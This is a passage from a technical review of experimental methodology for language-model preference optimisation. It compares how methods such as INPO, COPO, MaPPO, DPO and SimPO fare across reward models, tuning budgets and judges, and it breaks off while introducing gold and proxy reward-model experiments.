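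Swapping the preference model also changed how the training pairs were selected. The scalar model scored eight responses, and the highest and lowest became the training pair. The pairwise model ran a knockout tournament, in which winners met winners and losers met losers until one of each remained. The researchers then compared those two again and kept the pair only if the winner won again. The two columns therefore differ in the models' judgements, the way responses were selected and the prompts that were discarded. The comparison of methods within a column is still valid, but the difference between columns is the effect of the whole labelling procedure.

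A second crossed table in the same paper compares INPO with and without its KL penalty under both reward models. The penalty adds 2.2 points on AlpacaEval 2 with the scalar model and 1.0 with the pairwise one. On Arena-Hard it adds 1.1 and 1.3, so its effect there is almost the same with either model. Even without the penalty, INPO leads iterative DPO by 7.1 and 13.1 points on AlpacaEval 2, so most of its lead comes from the rest of the method.

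Zhang and colleagues tested SPPO, a third method in the main comparison, only with the pairwise reward model, because it uses that model's scores to estimate each response's average chance of beating the others. A run with a scalar reward model also looks possible, since the Bradley-Terry formula turns two scalar rewards into a probability. With the pairwise model, SPPO beat iterative DPO by 4.3 points on AlpacaEval 2 and lost to it by 0.4 points on Arena-Hard. It is unknown whether SPPO would keep its AlpacaEval 2 lead with a different reward model.

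### COPO and SELM with a small and a large reward model

INPO's lead was large next to the effect of its reward model. In *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report a method, COPO, whose lead was small next to that effect. COPO adds a bonus to DPO for writing responses unlike those the model has already trained on. Prompts and responses almost never repeat exactly, so COPO has to estimate how familiar a response is. A small network does this by learning to predict random coin flips. Each time a response appears, it comes with a new set of flips, each either +1 or −1. After $m$ appearances, the best prediction for each coin is the average of its $m$ flips, and the expected square of that average is $1/m$. The square of the network's output therefore estimates one over the count.

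The main comparison is with SELM, an earlier method that steers DPO towards responses that might have high rewards. Both methods started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and trained for three rounds. In each round the model wrote one new response per prompt, and a reward model ranked it against two existing responses from the UltraFeedback dataset. The reward model was the 0.4-billion-parameter PairRM for most of the paper and the 8-billion-parameter ArmoRM in an appendix. The scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

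| | PairRM | ArmoRM | Reward-model effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 33.17 | not run | unknown |
| SELM | 34.67 | 39.21 | +4.54 |
| COPO | 35.54 | 41.78 | +6.24 |
| **COPO's lead over SELM** | +0.87 | +2.57 | *interaction* +1.70 |

Changing the reward model made a difference of 4.5 to 6.2 points, and changing the method made a difference of 0.9 to 2.6. SELM with ArmoRM beats COPO with PairRM by 3.7 points. If the SELM paper had used ArmoRM and the COPO paper had used PairRM, a reader comparing them would have wrongly ranked SELM above COPO.

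Bai and colleagues suggest that COPO gained more from ArmoRM because it produces a wider range of responses, which need a more accurate reward model to label them. This is plausible, but an interaction of 1.7 points from single runs is weak evidence. COPO's 0.87-point lead over SELM with PairRM is also fragile. COPO scored 33.76, 35.54 or 34.82 depending on the weight of its bonus, and the lowest score is below SELM's. SELM also leads by 34.78 to 32.94 on the raw win rate, which is not corrected for length. The researchers trained COPO with LoRA, which updates a small set of added parameters, whereas the baseline scores come from full training, so the method effect also includes that difference.

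COPO's lead over SELM also depends on the amount of data. With a fifth of the preference data, and apparently still using PairRM for ranking, COPO scored 31.80 and SELM 29.25, a lead of about 2.6 points. The lead was about the same with a strong reward model, but under one point in the paper's main comparison.

### MaPPO with four reward models

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MaPPO*, went further and ran a baseline and their own method with four reward models each. MaPPO changes one thing in the DPO loss:

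$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \Delta_r\, \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

The new factor $\Delta_r$ is the gap between the winner's and the loser's rewards, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the gap is 1, the loss is ordinary DPO. In one of the paper's examples, two answers to an arithmetic question are both correct and have rewards of 0.95 and 0.91. DPO would still push down the second answer's probability, but MaPPO multiplies the second answer's term in the loss by 0.04, so it barely lowers that probability.

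Iterative DPO uses only the reward model's choice of best and worst response, while MaPPO also uses the size of the gap between their scores. A reward model with good rankings but meaningless gaps could therefore help iterative DPO and not MaPPO, which makes the reward model an especially important factor to cross.

The table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Before training, the model scored 10.85 on AlpacaEval 2 and 10.2 on Arena-Hard in this paper's evaluation. "BT" is the scalar reward model that Zhang and colleagues had used. The other names are the researchers' own labels.

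| Reward model | AlpacaEval 2: iterative DPO | With MaPPO | Method effect | Arena-Hard: iterative DPO | With MaPPO | Method effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BT | 29.47 | 32.68 | +3.21 | 25.6 | 31.0 | +5.4 |
| UA | 25.61 | 27.83 | +2.22 | 30.4 | 33.7 | +3.3 |
| MoE | 12.69 | 16.69 | +4.00 | 8.1 | 16.4 | +8.3 |
| Low quality | 11.24 | 15.76 | +4.52 | 13.4 | 16.1 | +2.7 |

MaPPO beats iterative DPO in all eight comparisons. On AlpacaEval 2 it leads by 2.2 to 4.5 points, while changing the reward model moves the iterative DPO baseline by 18 points. Much of that 18-point range comes from two reward models that barely improved the starting model when used for training. Between the two useful ones, BT and UA, the difference is 3.9 points for iterative DPO and 4.9 for MaPPO, a little more than the gain from switching methods. Switching to MaPPO did not make up for a worse reward model here,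 since iterative DPO with BT beats MaPPO with any of the other three on AlpacaEval 2.

Under both methods, UA is worse than BT on AlpacaEval 2 and better on Arena-Hard. Which reward model is better therefore depends on the benchmark, even within one experiment, so anyone claiming that a lead grows with reward-model quality has to state how they measured that quality.

The interaction between training method and reward model depends on the starting model. When Lan and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MaPPO's lead on AlpacaEval 2 was 2.0 points with the low-quality reward model, 3.9 with UA and 5.3 with BT. The lead rose with the baseline's score, whereas with Llama the two weakest reward models gave the largest leads. On Arena-Hard, Qwen trained with iterative DPO scored higher with UA (55.1) than with BT (46.9), but with MaPPO it scored higher with BT (61.6) than with UA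 (59.4). A developer who chose the reward model by testing it with iterative DPO would therefore have picked UA, although MaPPO scored 2.2 points higher with BT.

The standard errors reported for AlpacaEval 2, 1.0 to 1.7 points per score, are small compared with most of MaPPO's leads over iterative DPO, but not compared with the differences between those leads. The experiment is therefore good evidence that MaPPO beats iterative DPO with a range of reward models, but weaker evidence about which reward model gives it the largest lead.

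### Parallel, growing, vanishing and reversed leads

These results fall into a few patterns, and each calls for a different conclusion about the method.

In a parallel shift, a method's lead stays about the same whichever reward model is used. INPO's KL penalty on Arena-Hard is the clearest example, and MaPPO with Llama on AlpacaEval 2 comes fairly close. In these cases it is reasonable to report one number for the method and expect it to hold roughly for a similar, untested reward model.

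A method's lead can also grow with the quality of the reward model, as COPO's did over SELM and MaPPO's did with Qwen. This is possibly because the new method makes more use of the reward model, either by using the gaps between its scores or by scoring a wider range of responses with it. In such cases, readers need to know how good their own reward model is before expecting the published gain.

The new method's lead may instead vanish when the reward model improves. This would suggest that the method was compensating for a defect in the weaker reward model, for example by discounting unreliable labels. The two methods can also perform similarly because both have reached the limit of what the starting model can do. Repeating the comparison with a stronger starting model would help to tell these explanations apart.

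In a reversal, the old method wins with one of the reward models, so neither method is better overall and only combinations of method and reward model can be ranked.

No new method loses its lead outright on AlpacaEval 2 or Arena-Hard in the three crossed tables, but one does in a related experiment that varies the dataset. In *Sail into the Headwind* (2024), Rashidinejad and Tian compared 15 methods, including their own POWER-DL, which limits how far a few unreliable preference labels can move the model. In two of the settings, they started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had it write new responses to a set of prompts, and a reward model picked the best and worst responses. The prompts came from HelpSteer2 in one setting and from the much larger UltraFeedback in the other. These are some of the length-controlled scores on AlpacaEval 2.

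| Method | HelpSteer2 prompts | UltraFeedback prompts | Lead over DPO, HelpSteer2 | Lead over DPO, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.87 | 44.20 | | |
| POWER-DL | 47.16 | 48.97 | +6.3 | +4.8 |
| SimPO | 43.23 | 43.24 | +2.4 | −1.0 |
| IPO | 42.95 | 36.63 | +2.1 | −7.6 |

POWER-DL's lead is roughly the same in both settings. SimPO, which drops the reference model from the DPO loss and adjusts for response length, leads in only one. IPO, which replaces the DPO loss with a squared one, goes from beating DPO to losing badly. Rashidinejad and Tian tuned each method separately in each setting, so a badly chosen hyperparameter is a less likely explanation than usual. But the settings differ in their prompts and in the number of responses per prompt (ten in one, five in the other), while the reward model, ArmoRM, is apparently the same. The results therefore show how easily the ranking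 of two methods can depend on the training signal as a whole, but not what a new reward model would do on fixed prompts.

Some of these patterns depend on the scale of the score. Win rates can't go below 0%, and a rise from 11% to 16% is larger in relative terms than a rise from 29% to 33%. With Llama, MaPPO's leads over iterative DPO are similar in points, 4.5 with the low-quality reward model and 3.2 with BT. In odds (the win rate divided by the loss rate), the leads differ much more, at 48% with the low-quality model and 16% with BT. Both descriptions are correct. A reversal is safer to report because it doesn't depend on the choice of scale. If IPO is above DPO in one column and below it in the other, that remains true under any conversion that keeps higher scores higher.

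Sorting reward models by the baseline's score, as in the comparison of MaPPO's leads above, can also mislead. If the baseline run scores low by chance, the reward model looks poor and the new method's lead looks large. Measuring reward-model quality on separate data avoids this.

### Choosing the set of reward models

Swapping reward models tests a method only as far as the reward models differ. Suppose the reward that model $j$ gives is made up of three parts:

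$$r_j(x,y) = q(x,y) + s(x,y) + u_j(x,y)$$

where $q$ is the real quality of the response, $s$ is an error that all the reward models share and $u_j$ is an error peculiar to model $j$. Reward models that learned from the same comparisons are likely to share a lot of $s$. If the labellers liked long answers with bullet points, all of the models learned to like them. A new method that is simply quicker to discover bullet points will then keep its lead under every reward model in the set. The experimenter sees a reassuring row of positive method effects, but has only tested whether the lead depends on $u_j$.

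This worry applies to the INPO experiment. Both of its preference models are built on Llama 3 8B and come from the same open-source training pipeline, and the model being trained is also Llama 3 8B. Swapping the scalar model for the pairwise one is therefore a fair way to test whether INPO's lead depends on the form of the preference model, but a poor way to test whether it depends on whose preferences the model learned. PairRM and ArmoRM differ far more, in size, base model, training data and form. That makes COPO's lead more convincing where it holds, but it is unclear which of these differences produced the 4.5 to 6.2 points.

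A set that serves both purposes changes one property at a time from a common starting point. A laboratory that wants to train a Llama model with two methods could use these four:

| Reward model | Base model | Source of its comparisons | Form | What changes from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Llama | Human votes | Scalar | |
| B | Llama | Human votes | Pairwise | Form |
| C | Llama | GPT-4's verdicts | Scalar | Training data |
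| D | Qwen | Human votes | Scalar | Base model |

Two methods and four reward models make eight runs. If the method effect is the same with A and B but drops with C, the method's advantage depends on whose preferences the reward model learned, and the laboratory should look for a habit that GPT-4 rewards more or less than people do. The base model needs its own row because Malik and colleagues found that reward models from another family gave much worse results when used to train a Tulu model, despite their high benchmark scores. At least one reward model should also be unrelated to the final judge, to guard against preference leakage.

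Reward models with different names may still rank responses in nearly the same way. One way to check, which needs no training, is to have the starting model write eight responses to each of a few thousand prompts, score them with every reward model, and count how often two reward models give the same responses the highest and lowest scores. If they do so for nine prompts in ten, DPO will train on almost the same data with either of them, and a small interaction between training method and reward model would mean little. The check only covers responses from the starting model, and the reward models could disagree more on those written later in training.

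It also helps to identify what one method uses from the reward model that its rival doesn't. MaPPO uses the gaps between rewards, whereas iterative DPO uses only their order. Stretching or squeezing a scalar reward model's scores without changing their order would therefore leave iterative DPO's training pairs and expected score unchanged, so any change in MaPPO's score would come from its use of the gaps. Lan and colleagues make the related theoretical point that many changes to how MaPPO uses the rewards are equivalent to replacing the reward model with a rescaled one.

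A deliberately weak reward model, like the one Lan and colleagues included, is useful in a limited way. When the baseline hardly improves on the starting model, as with Llama (11.24 against 10.85), the comparison mostly measures how well each method handles bad labels. A method could do well on that comparison and still offer no benefit to a developer with a good reward model.

### When only the new method gets the swap

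Many papers test a new method with several reward models but the baseline with only one. The results show how the choice of reward model affects the new method, but not whether it keeps its lead over the baseline with the added ones, even if the table is labelled a robustness test.

The INPO scores show how large the error can be. Suppose Zhang and colleagues had not run iterative DPO with the pairwise model. On AlpacaEval 2, readers would know that the pairwise model raised INPO's score from 37.6 to 42.6 and that iterative DPO scored 28.3 with the scalar model. They would naturally guess that iterative DPO would also gain 5.0 points and reach 33.3, which is 9.3 points behind INPO. It actually scored 28.5, which is 14.1 points behind. On Arena-Hard, the same guess gives iterative DPO 27.3, but it scored 29.6, so the guess overstates INPO's lead. The two errors, 4.8 and 2.3 points, equal the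 interactions in the table, which cannot be calculated when a cell is missing.

COPO was tested with both PairRM and ArmoRM, but online DPO only with PairRM. COPO with ArmoRM scored 41.78, 8.6 points above online DPO with PairRM at 33.17, but an unknown part of that lead comes from ArmoRM. If online DPO gained as much from ArmoRM as SELM did, it would score 37.7 and COPO would lead by 4.1. If it gained as much as COPO did, COPO would lead by 2.4, the same as with PairRM. Bai and colleagues could have settled this by also training online DPO with ArmoRM.

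## Giving each method the same information and the same tuning

A comparison can be unfair even if every method trains with the same reward model. Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 prompts and uses ArmoRM for both offline DPO and PPO. For DPO, ArmoRM ranks two responses to each prompt before training starts, which takes 20,000 scores. PPO goes through the prompts eight times, and ArmoRM scores a new response to each prompt every time, which takes 80,000. If PPO wins, its update rule may be better, or it may have had more information about which responses ArmoRM scores highly. PPO may also win because the laboratory spent a month tuning it and only an afternoon tuning DPO.

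### What has to match

Besides the reward model and the judge, a fair comparison of methods holds six things equal.

| What to match | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
| Prompts | One method trains on prompts that resemble the benchmark's |
| Sampled responses per prompt | The best of ten responses is usually better than the best of five, so one method learns from better winners |
| Reward-model queries | One method gets more information about the preferences it should satisfy |
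| Training rounds | Later rounds use responses from an already improved model |
| Reference model | A better starting point raises the final score |
| Distance moved from the reference model | One method has simply trained harder |

The laboratory could give DPO its 80,000 scores by sampling eight responses to each prompt and training on the best and the worst. The query counts would then match, but DPO would still learn only from the starting model's responses, while PPO would get scores for the mistakes its model makes as it changes. PPO's model also has more chances to produce responses that ArmoRM overrates.

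### PPO as the baseline for methods that use a reward model

This mismatch matters most when a new method uses a reward model and its paper compares it only with offline DPO. Zhang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *DDO-RM*, a different group from the INPO researchers, make this point about their own experiment. Their method takes a list of candidate responses to a prompt, scores them with a reward model and calculates a target share for each:

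$$q_i \propto p_i\, e^{\eta r_i/\tau}$$

Here $p_i$ is the share the model currently gives candidate $i$, $r_i$ is the candidate's reward, $\eta$ is a step size and $\tau$ is a temperature. Training then moves the model's shares towards $q$. The formula exactly solves a KL-penalised objective like PPO's, restricted to the listed candidates, with the current model as the reference and $\tau/\eta$ in place of $\beta$.

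They tested DDO-RM against DPO on Pythia-410M, a very small model, using pairs from UltraFeedback. They measured how often the trained model gave the preferred response in a held-out pair the higher average log-probability. Over three runs, DDO-RM averaged 56.0% and DPO 52.4%, where guessing gives 50%. The researchers call this a sanity check. Because DPO has no explicit reward model to learn from, they consider the fair baseline to be PPO with the same reward model, the same prompts and a matched number of generated responses. They have not yet run that comparison.

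They are right about PPO, but DPO can be a fair baseline too. A laboratory can score the same pairs with the reward model and train DPO on the resulting labels. DPO would then learn from the same preferences as DDO-RM, and DDO-RM's remaining advantage would be using the size of the rewards as well as their order. In the published experiment, DPO learned from the dataset's labels and DDO-RM from a reward model's scores, so the method and the source of preferences changed together. This leaves the same two cells empty as in the AlpacaEval example with the old and new reward models.

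Zhang, Zuo and colleagues also suggest which methods to compare in other settings. Without a reward model, they would compare a method with DPO and its relatives. With several responses to each prompt, they would compare it with GRPO. Adding iterative methods gives three fair pairings:

| Type of method | Examples | What the runs share besides the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | DPO, SimPO, IPO | The same response pairs and the same labels |
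| Iterative | Iterative DPO, INPO | The number of rounds, the prompts in each round, and the responses and queries per prompt |
| Online | PPO, RLOO, GRPO, online DPO | The prompts, the number of fresh responses per step and the total number of queries |

A laboratory can still usefully compare methods of different types if it adds an intermediate run. To compare offline DPO with PPO, it can also train with online DPO. The difference between offline and online DPO measures the effect of fresh responses, because the loss stays the same, and the difference between online DPO and PPO measures the effect of PPO's update rule. A developer who has only a fixed set of labelled pairs doesn't need this extra run, because they can't use PPO without a reward model.

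Some methods with different names may have the same objective. Gaikwad (2025), in *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, wrote 33 methods in a common form, based on the gap between the scores of two responses, and concluded that ten of them have the same objective as DPO. If so, any difference in results between two of the ten must come from data, tuning or the details of optimisation. This is plausible for RSO, which changes how the training pairs are sampled.

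INPO is also among the ten, yet it beat iterative DPO by 8 to 14 points on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard with the same preference models. Gaikwad's equivalence concerns only which responses the ideal solution would favour. He notes that equivalent methods can have different gradients and end up with different parameters. The equivalence is therefore too weak to predict benchmark scores, but it is a good reason to check the tuning before crediting a new loss for a gain.

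### Reward scales that differ a hundredfold

Even with matched prompts and queries, swapping the reward model can change how strongly a method trains the model. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) ran two reward models, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B and ArmoRM, on about 695 pairs from RewardBench. On pairs about helpfulness, the average gap between the two responses' scores was 6.4 for Skywork and 0.08 for ArmoRM, a ratio of about 80. On pairs about correctness, the ratio was roughly 200. Yet the two models were almost equally accurate on a small diagnostic set, at 93.5% for Skywork and 94.2% for ArmoRM.

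The scale matters because the objective subtracts $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reward. At the optimum, a reward gap of $\Delta$ between two responses multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring one by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give the short correct answer about bread and the long flawed one, and each reward model scores the short one higher by its average helpfulness gap. The table shows how often the optimal model would give the short answer.

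| KL coefficient $\beta$ | Skywork (gap 6.4) | ArmoRM (gap 0.08) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65.5% | 50.2% |
| 1 | 99.8% | 52.0% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 69.0% |
| 0.0125 | over 99.9% | 99.8% |

With $\beta = 1$, Skywork makes the model almost certain of one answer (a KL divergence of 0.68 from the reference model), while ArmoRM hardly changes it (0.0008). Someone who used $\beta = 1$ for both might conclude that ArmoRM is a poor training signal, even though the two reward models agree here about which answer is better.

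The mistake can also create a false interaction between method and reward model. DPO uses only the order of the two responses, so changing the reward scale does not affect it. PPO with a fixed $\beta$ would do much better with one reward model than with the other, and the table would seem to show that PPO depends more than DPO on the quality of the reward model.

Using the same $\beta$ for PPO and DPO does not make their tuning equivalent. When a reward model labels the pairs, the higher-scoring response is always the winner, and the DPO loss keeps falling as the trained model's log-probability gap between winner and loser grows. How far DPO moves the model then depends on the learning rate and the length of training as well as on $\beta$.

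One remedy is to normalise the rewards. The laboratory uses each reward model to score the reference model's responses to a fixed set of prompts, then divides that reward model's rewards by the standard deviation of those scores. Razin and colleagues put their reward models on one scale for a similar reason. Dividing by a single factor for each reward model keeps the differences between prompts, so a clear win still counts for more than a near-tie.

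GRPO rescales the rewards within each group of responses to a prompt, which loses some of this information. In Gaikwad's example, four responses have rewards of 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and −0.2. If the group contains only the first two, their normalised rewards are +1 and −1, a gap of 2. With all four, the gap between those two is about 0.9. Any group of two with unequal rewards has a gap of 2, whether the rewards are 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.51 and 0.50. This rescaling is part of GRPO, so a laboratory that adds it to another method has changed that method.

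Percentile ranks go further by removing every difference in scale. When selecting training pairs for *RainbowPO*, Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2025) replaced each reward with the response's rank among all the responses sampled for that prompt, because the spread of rewards varies between prompts. They report that this made the selection more stable. Ranks would make a test of MaPPO pointless, however, because MaPPO relies on the size of the gaps between rewards.

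Instead of normalising the rewards, the laboratory can retune $\beta$ for each reward model. Malik and colleagues did a limited check of this kind by rerunning their mismatched reward models with a weaker KL penalty. Retuning is safer than normalising because it also allows for differences in the shape of the rewards, but it needs several training runs for every combination of method and reward model.

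### Comparing methods at the same distance from the reference model

Retuning produces several models for each method, and plotting all of them is more informative than reporting only the best. To measure how far a model has moved from the reference model, the laboratory samples the model's responses to a fixed set of prompts and averages $\log \big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, which estimates the KL divergence. It then plots reward against KL for each method. If the methods use different reward models, the vertical axis has to be an independent judge's score, because the training rewards have different units.

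Suppose a new method scores 45% at a KL divergence of 30 and the old one scores 41% at 15. The old method might also reach 45% at a divergence of 30 if it were trained for longer. Both results would then lie on the same curve of score against divergence, and the new loss would have added nothing. If the new method's curve is higher at every divergence, its lead doesn't depend on how much each model was trained. If the curves cross, the better method depends on how much divergence the developer is willing to accept.

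*Towards Improved Preference Optimization Pipeline* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) includes a similar plot. DPO can lower the probability of the preferred responses, as long as it lowers that of the rejected ones more. The researchers found that a small drop helps and a large one hurts, so they added a penalty that starts only when the drop exceeds a set budget. They then trained models with many settings and plotted each one's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 against the log-probability it gave to preferred responses.

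The penalty hardly changed the best scores. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it raised DPO from 73.1 to 74.4 on AlpacaEval 2 and lowered it from 80.5 to 79.3 on Arena-Hard. SimPO rose from 85.3 to 85.9 on AlpacaEval 2 and stayed at 89.3 on Arena-Hard. The benefit is clearer in the plots, where models with the penalty did better when the log-probability had fallen only a little.

However, the penalty acts directly on the quantity on the horizontal axis, which gives the penalised method a built-in advantage. A model could also keep the probability of these responses steady while changing what it writes. Measuring KL on the models' own responses would be a fairer test.

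### How much tuning alone can change

The reward scale is one reason to tune each method separately, and the size of tuning's effect is another. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with DPO and a grid of learning rates and values of $\beta$. They scored the results on eleven benchmarks. Four were chat benchmarks judged by a language model, and for these they repeated the scoring with two judges, Qwen3-Next-80B and Google's Gemma 4 31B. The training and evaluation, including some extra runs with Llama models, took 11,849 hours on Nvidia H100 chips.

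With the 4-billion-parameter model, the best and worst settings were about 295 Elo points apart, so the best would win about 84.5% of comparisons with the worst. DPO gained 176 points over the model before preference optimisation, and the worst settings left the model below that starting point. Frick and colleagues found only 44 points between their best and worst reward models. The comparison is rough because the two scales come from different judges and few developers would keep the worst setting in a grid. But a badly tuned baseline could clearly lose more than most new methods claim to gain.

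The best settings also changed with the training data. Mahadik and colleagues tuned DPO on one preference dataset, Dolci-Instruct-DPO, and tested the winning setting on UltraFeedback. They scored it from 0, for the best of nine shared settings, to 1, for the worst. The score was 0 for the smallest model, 0.25 and 0.67 for the next two, and 1 for the two largest. Settings tuned with one reward model could therefore be a bad choice for another. This experiment swapped the whole dataset, so it doesn't show how much a change of labels alone would matter.

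Tuning on a small model to save money did not work either. The setting that performed best at 1.7 billion parameters was the worst of the nine at 4 billion.

All of these runs used DPO, so they show how far a comparison could be skewed but not how often one method overtakes another. *RainbowPO* gives a direct example. Zhao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with several methods, using ArmoRM to pick the best and worst of five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt. They first gave every method one pass through the data, then gave DPO, SimPO and their own method three passes and further tuned the hyperparameters of DPO and SimPO. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

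| Method | GPT-4 Turbo, one pass | GPT-4 Turbo, three passes | Llama 3 70B, one pass | Llama 3 70B, three passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 37.95 | 43.65 | 55.46 | 60.13 |
| SimPO | 47.96 | 48.40 | 61.94 | 60.90 |
| RainbowPO | 48.08 | 51.66 | 61.36 | 63.94 |

With tuned baselines, SimPO's lead over DPO fell from 10.0 points to 4.8 with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and from 6.5 to 0.8 with Llama 3 70B. RainbowPO was level with SimPO after one pass and about three points ahead after three passes. Rashidinejad and Tian also tuned each method in a closely matching setting, but found that DPO beat SimPO by one point. So two groups that both tuned their baselines disagreed about whether DPO or SimPO is better.

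Zhao and colleagues mainly wanted to find out which parts of the newer methods help. They split the variants of DPO into seven components and added these to DPO one at a time. The table shows the change in the length-controlled win rate for the six added to plain DPO.

| Component added to DPO | GPT-4 Turbo as judge | Llama 3 70B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Divide log-probabilities by response length | +2.39 | +3.59 |
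| Blend the reference model with a fixed margin | −1.70 | +2.89 |
| Weight pairs by the reference model's uncertainty | −0.74 | +2.28 |
| Replace the logistic loss with IPO's squared loss | −2.35 | +0.35 |
| Require the winner to lead by a margin | −0.18 | +1.23 |
| Select training pairs by rejection sampling | +0.99 | +1.08 |

The seventh component is an extra term that trains the model to imitate the winning responses. Adding it to DPO with length normalisation lowered the scores by 4.37 and 0.95 points. The researchers dropped this component and the last three in the table, and combined the other three in RainbowPO.

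Only length normalisation has strong support from this table. Four of the six components raise scores with one judge and lower them with the other, and the standard error with GPT-4 Turbo is about 0.75 points per score, so some of the effects are within the noise. The components also interact. Averaged over raw and length-controlled scores from both judges, blending the reference model added 0.04 points to plain DPO but 1.59 to DPO with length normalisation. A change to the learning-rate warm-up, which isn't part of any method, added 1.07 points with GPT-4 Turbo, more than any of the six components alone except length normalisation. A paper that changed the warm-up only for its new method could wrongly attribute the gain to the loss.

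Chen, Liu and colleagues also argue that earlier papers under-tuned their baselines, so they tuned every method they trained. How the methods ranked still depended on which model labelled the data. They sampled five responses to each prompt and used either ArmoRM or a Llama 3.1 chat model to choose the preference pair. The chat model compared the responses one after another, keeping the winner each time. These are some of the win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with Mixtral-8x7B as the judge.

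| Method | ArmoRM labels | Llama 3.1 8B labels | Llama 3.1 70B labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58.07 | 72.86 | 73.11 |
| SimPO | 65.16 | 66.77 | 85.32 |
| CPO | 55.71 | 82.86 | 79.69 |

CPO, whose loss is like SimPO's with an added term for imitating the winning responses, came last of the three methods with ArmoRM's labels and first with Llama 3.1 8B's. SimPO beat DPO by 7 points, lost to it by 6 and then beat it by 12. These reversals are larger than most of the interactions in the crossed tables for INPO, COPO and MaPPO. The same paper's results for Mistral are less useful here because the DPO, IPO and SimPO scores with ArmoRM's labels come from publicly released models that other groups trained.

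### An equal search and a separate selector

Even when every method is tuned, some may be searched more thoroughly than others. Chen, Liu and colleagues list eight learning rates for all methods. They also list two values of $\beta$ for DPO, six combinations of method-specific settings for SimPO, and thirty for SimPO with their penalty. If they tried every combination, they did 16 runs for DPO, 48 for SimPO and 240 for SimPO with the penalty.

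Trying more settings tends to produce a higher best score even when none of the settings is better than the others. Suppose every setting is equally good and each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The best of 16 scores will be about 2.6 points too high on average, and the best of 240 about 4.2. This 1.6-point difference is larger than the 0.6 points that the penalty added to SimPO's score on AlpacaEval 2. In practice, the settings aren't equally good and their errors are partly shared, so the true bias is probably smaller, but it always favours the method with more settings.

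Each method should get the same number of trials, or the same total computing time if one method takes much longer per run. The search should cover the learning rate, the strength of the penalty, the length of training and any settings the method adds. A method with four settings then has to be tuned in as many trials as a method with two, which is the same constraint a developer would face when adopting it.

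The best evidence on how many tuning trials are enough comes from outside language models. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) tuned ten algorithms that learn to control robots and play games from recorded data, with up to 200 trials per algorithm on each of 114 datasets. On the continuous-control tasks, most of the improvement came in the first 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle, so a comparison may need more trials even after scores level off. The choice of hyperparameters also caused more variation than the random seed in 92% of cases, so extra seeds can't make up for a narrow search.

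Averaging the scores of the top quarter of each algorithm's settings gave nearly the same ranking as retraining with several seeds. Preference-optimisation papers could report this average beside the best score, because it depends much less on one lucky run.

The comparison also needs a way to choose each method's settings and checkpoint. DPO's validation loss, its loss on held-out pairs, is a poor guide. Mahadik and colleagues found that the setting with the lowest validation loss scored, on average, about halfway between the best and worst settings on their benchmarks. For the smallest model, it was the worst setting on the chat benchmarks. The training reward is no better, because it keeps rising during reward over-optimisation. Selecting with the final judge is convenient, but it tunes the model to that judge's preferences. Zhao and colleagues chose their rejection-sampling temperature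 using results on AlpacaEval 2, the benchmark they report, so their scores are probably somewhat optimistic.

Every method should get the same search budget. The model used to select settings should not be the final judge or closely related to it, and it should be unrelated to the training reward model. It should score responses to prompts that are in neither the training set nor the benchmark. If GPT-4 Turbo is the final judge, for example, a Gemma model could select the settings, provided that the reward model wasn't trained on preference labels from Gemma.

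Following this rule need not reduce accuracy much. Mahadik and colleagues' two judges ranked the nine shared settings almost identically for the four larger models, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.98. For the smallest model the correlation was −0.27, perhaps because its responses were too similar to tell apart. A developer who used only one judge would not have noticed the problem.

Equal tuning takes a lot of computing time. With two methods, four reward models and 25 trials for each combination, a laboratory would need 200 full training runs. Partial runs can reduce that number. Mahadik and colleagues found that the ranking of settings about 30% of the way through training had a correlation of 0.63 to 0.90 with the final ranking. If the laboratory trains all 25 settings to that point and finishes only the best three, each combination takes the equivalent of 9.6 full runs, or about 77 in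 total. They tested only DPO. PPO's early ranking may be less reliable, because a setting that exploits the reward model can look best before the quality of the responses starts to fall.

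## Experiments in which the true judge is known

Even when every method gets the same tuning, a benchmark score depends both on how well the method learned the preferences in its training data and on how closely the benchmark judge's preferences match them. Researchers can remove the second influence by choosing a strong reward model as the true judge. This model labels the training pairs, several methods train on them, and the same model scores the results. Its preferences are correct by definition, even where a person would disagree. Differences in score then measure how well each method optimises a known target.

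Researchers can let the methods use the true judge during training, so that the reward model and the judge are the same network. They can also train a second reward model on the true judge's labels and have the methods optimise that, much as developers do with a reward model learnt from people's votes. Running both experiments shows how much worse the results are when the reward model is imperfect.

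### Gold and proxy reward models

The design goes back to Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human votes to measure reward over-optimisation would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on these labels, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and optimised a language model against each proxy using either PPO or best-of-$n$ sampling. They then used the gold model to score the optimised responses.

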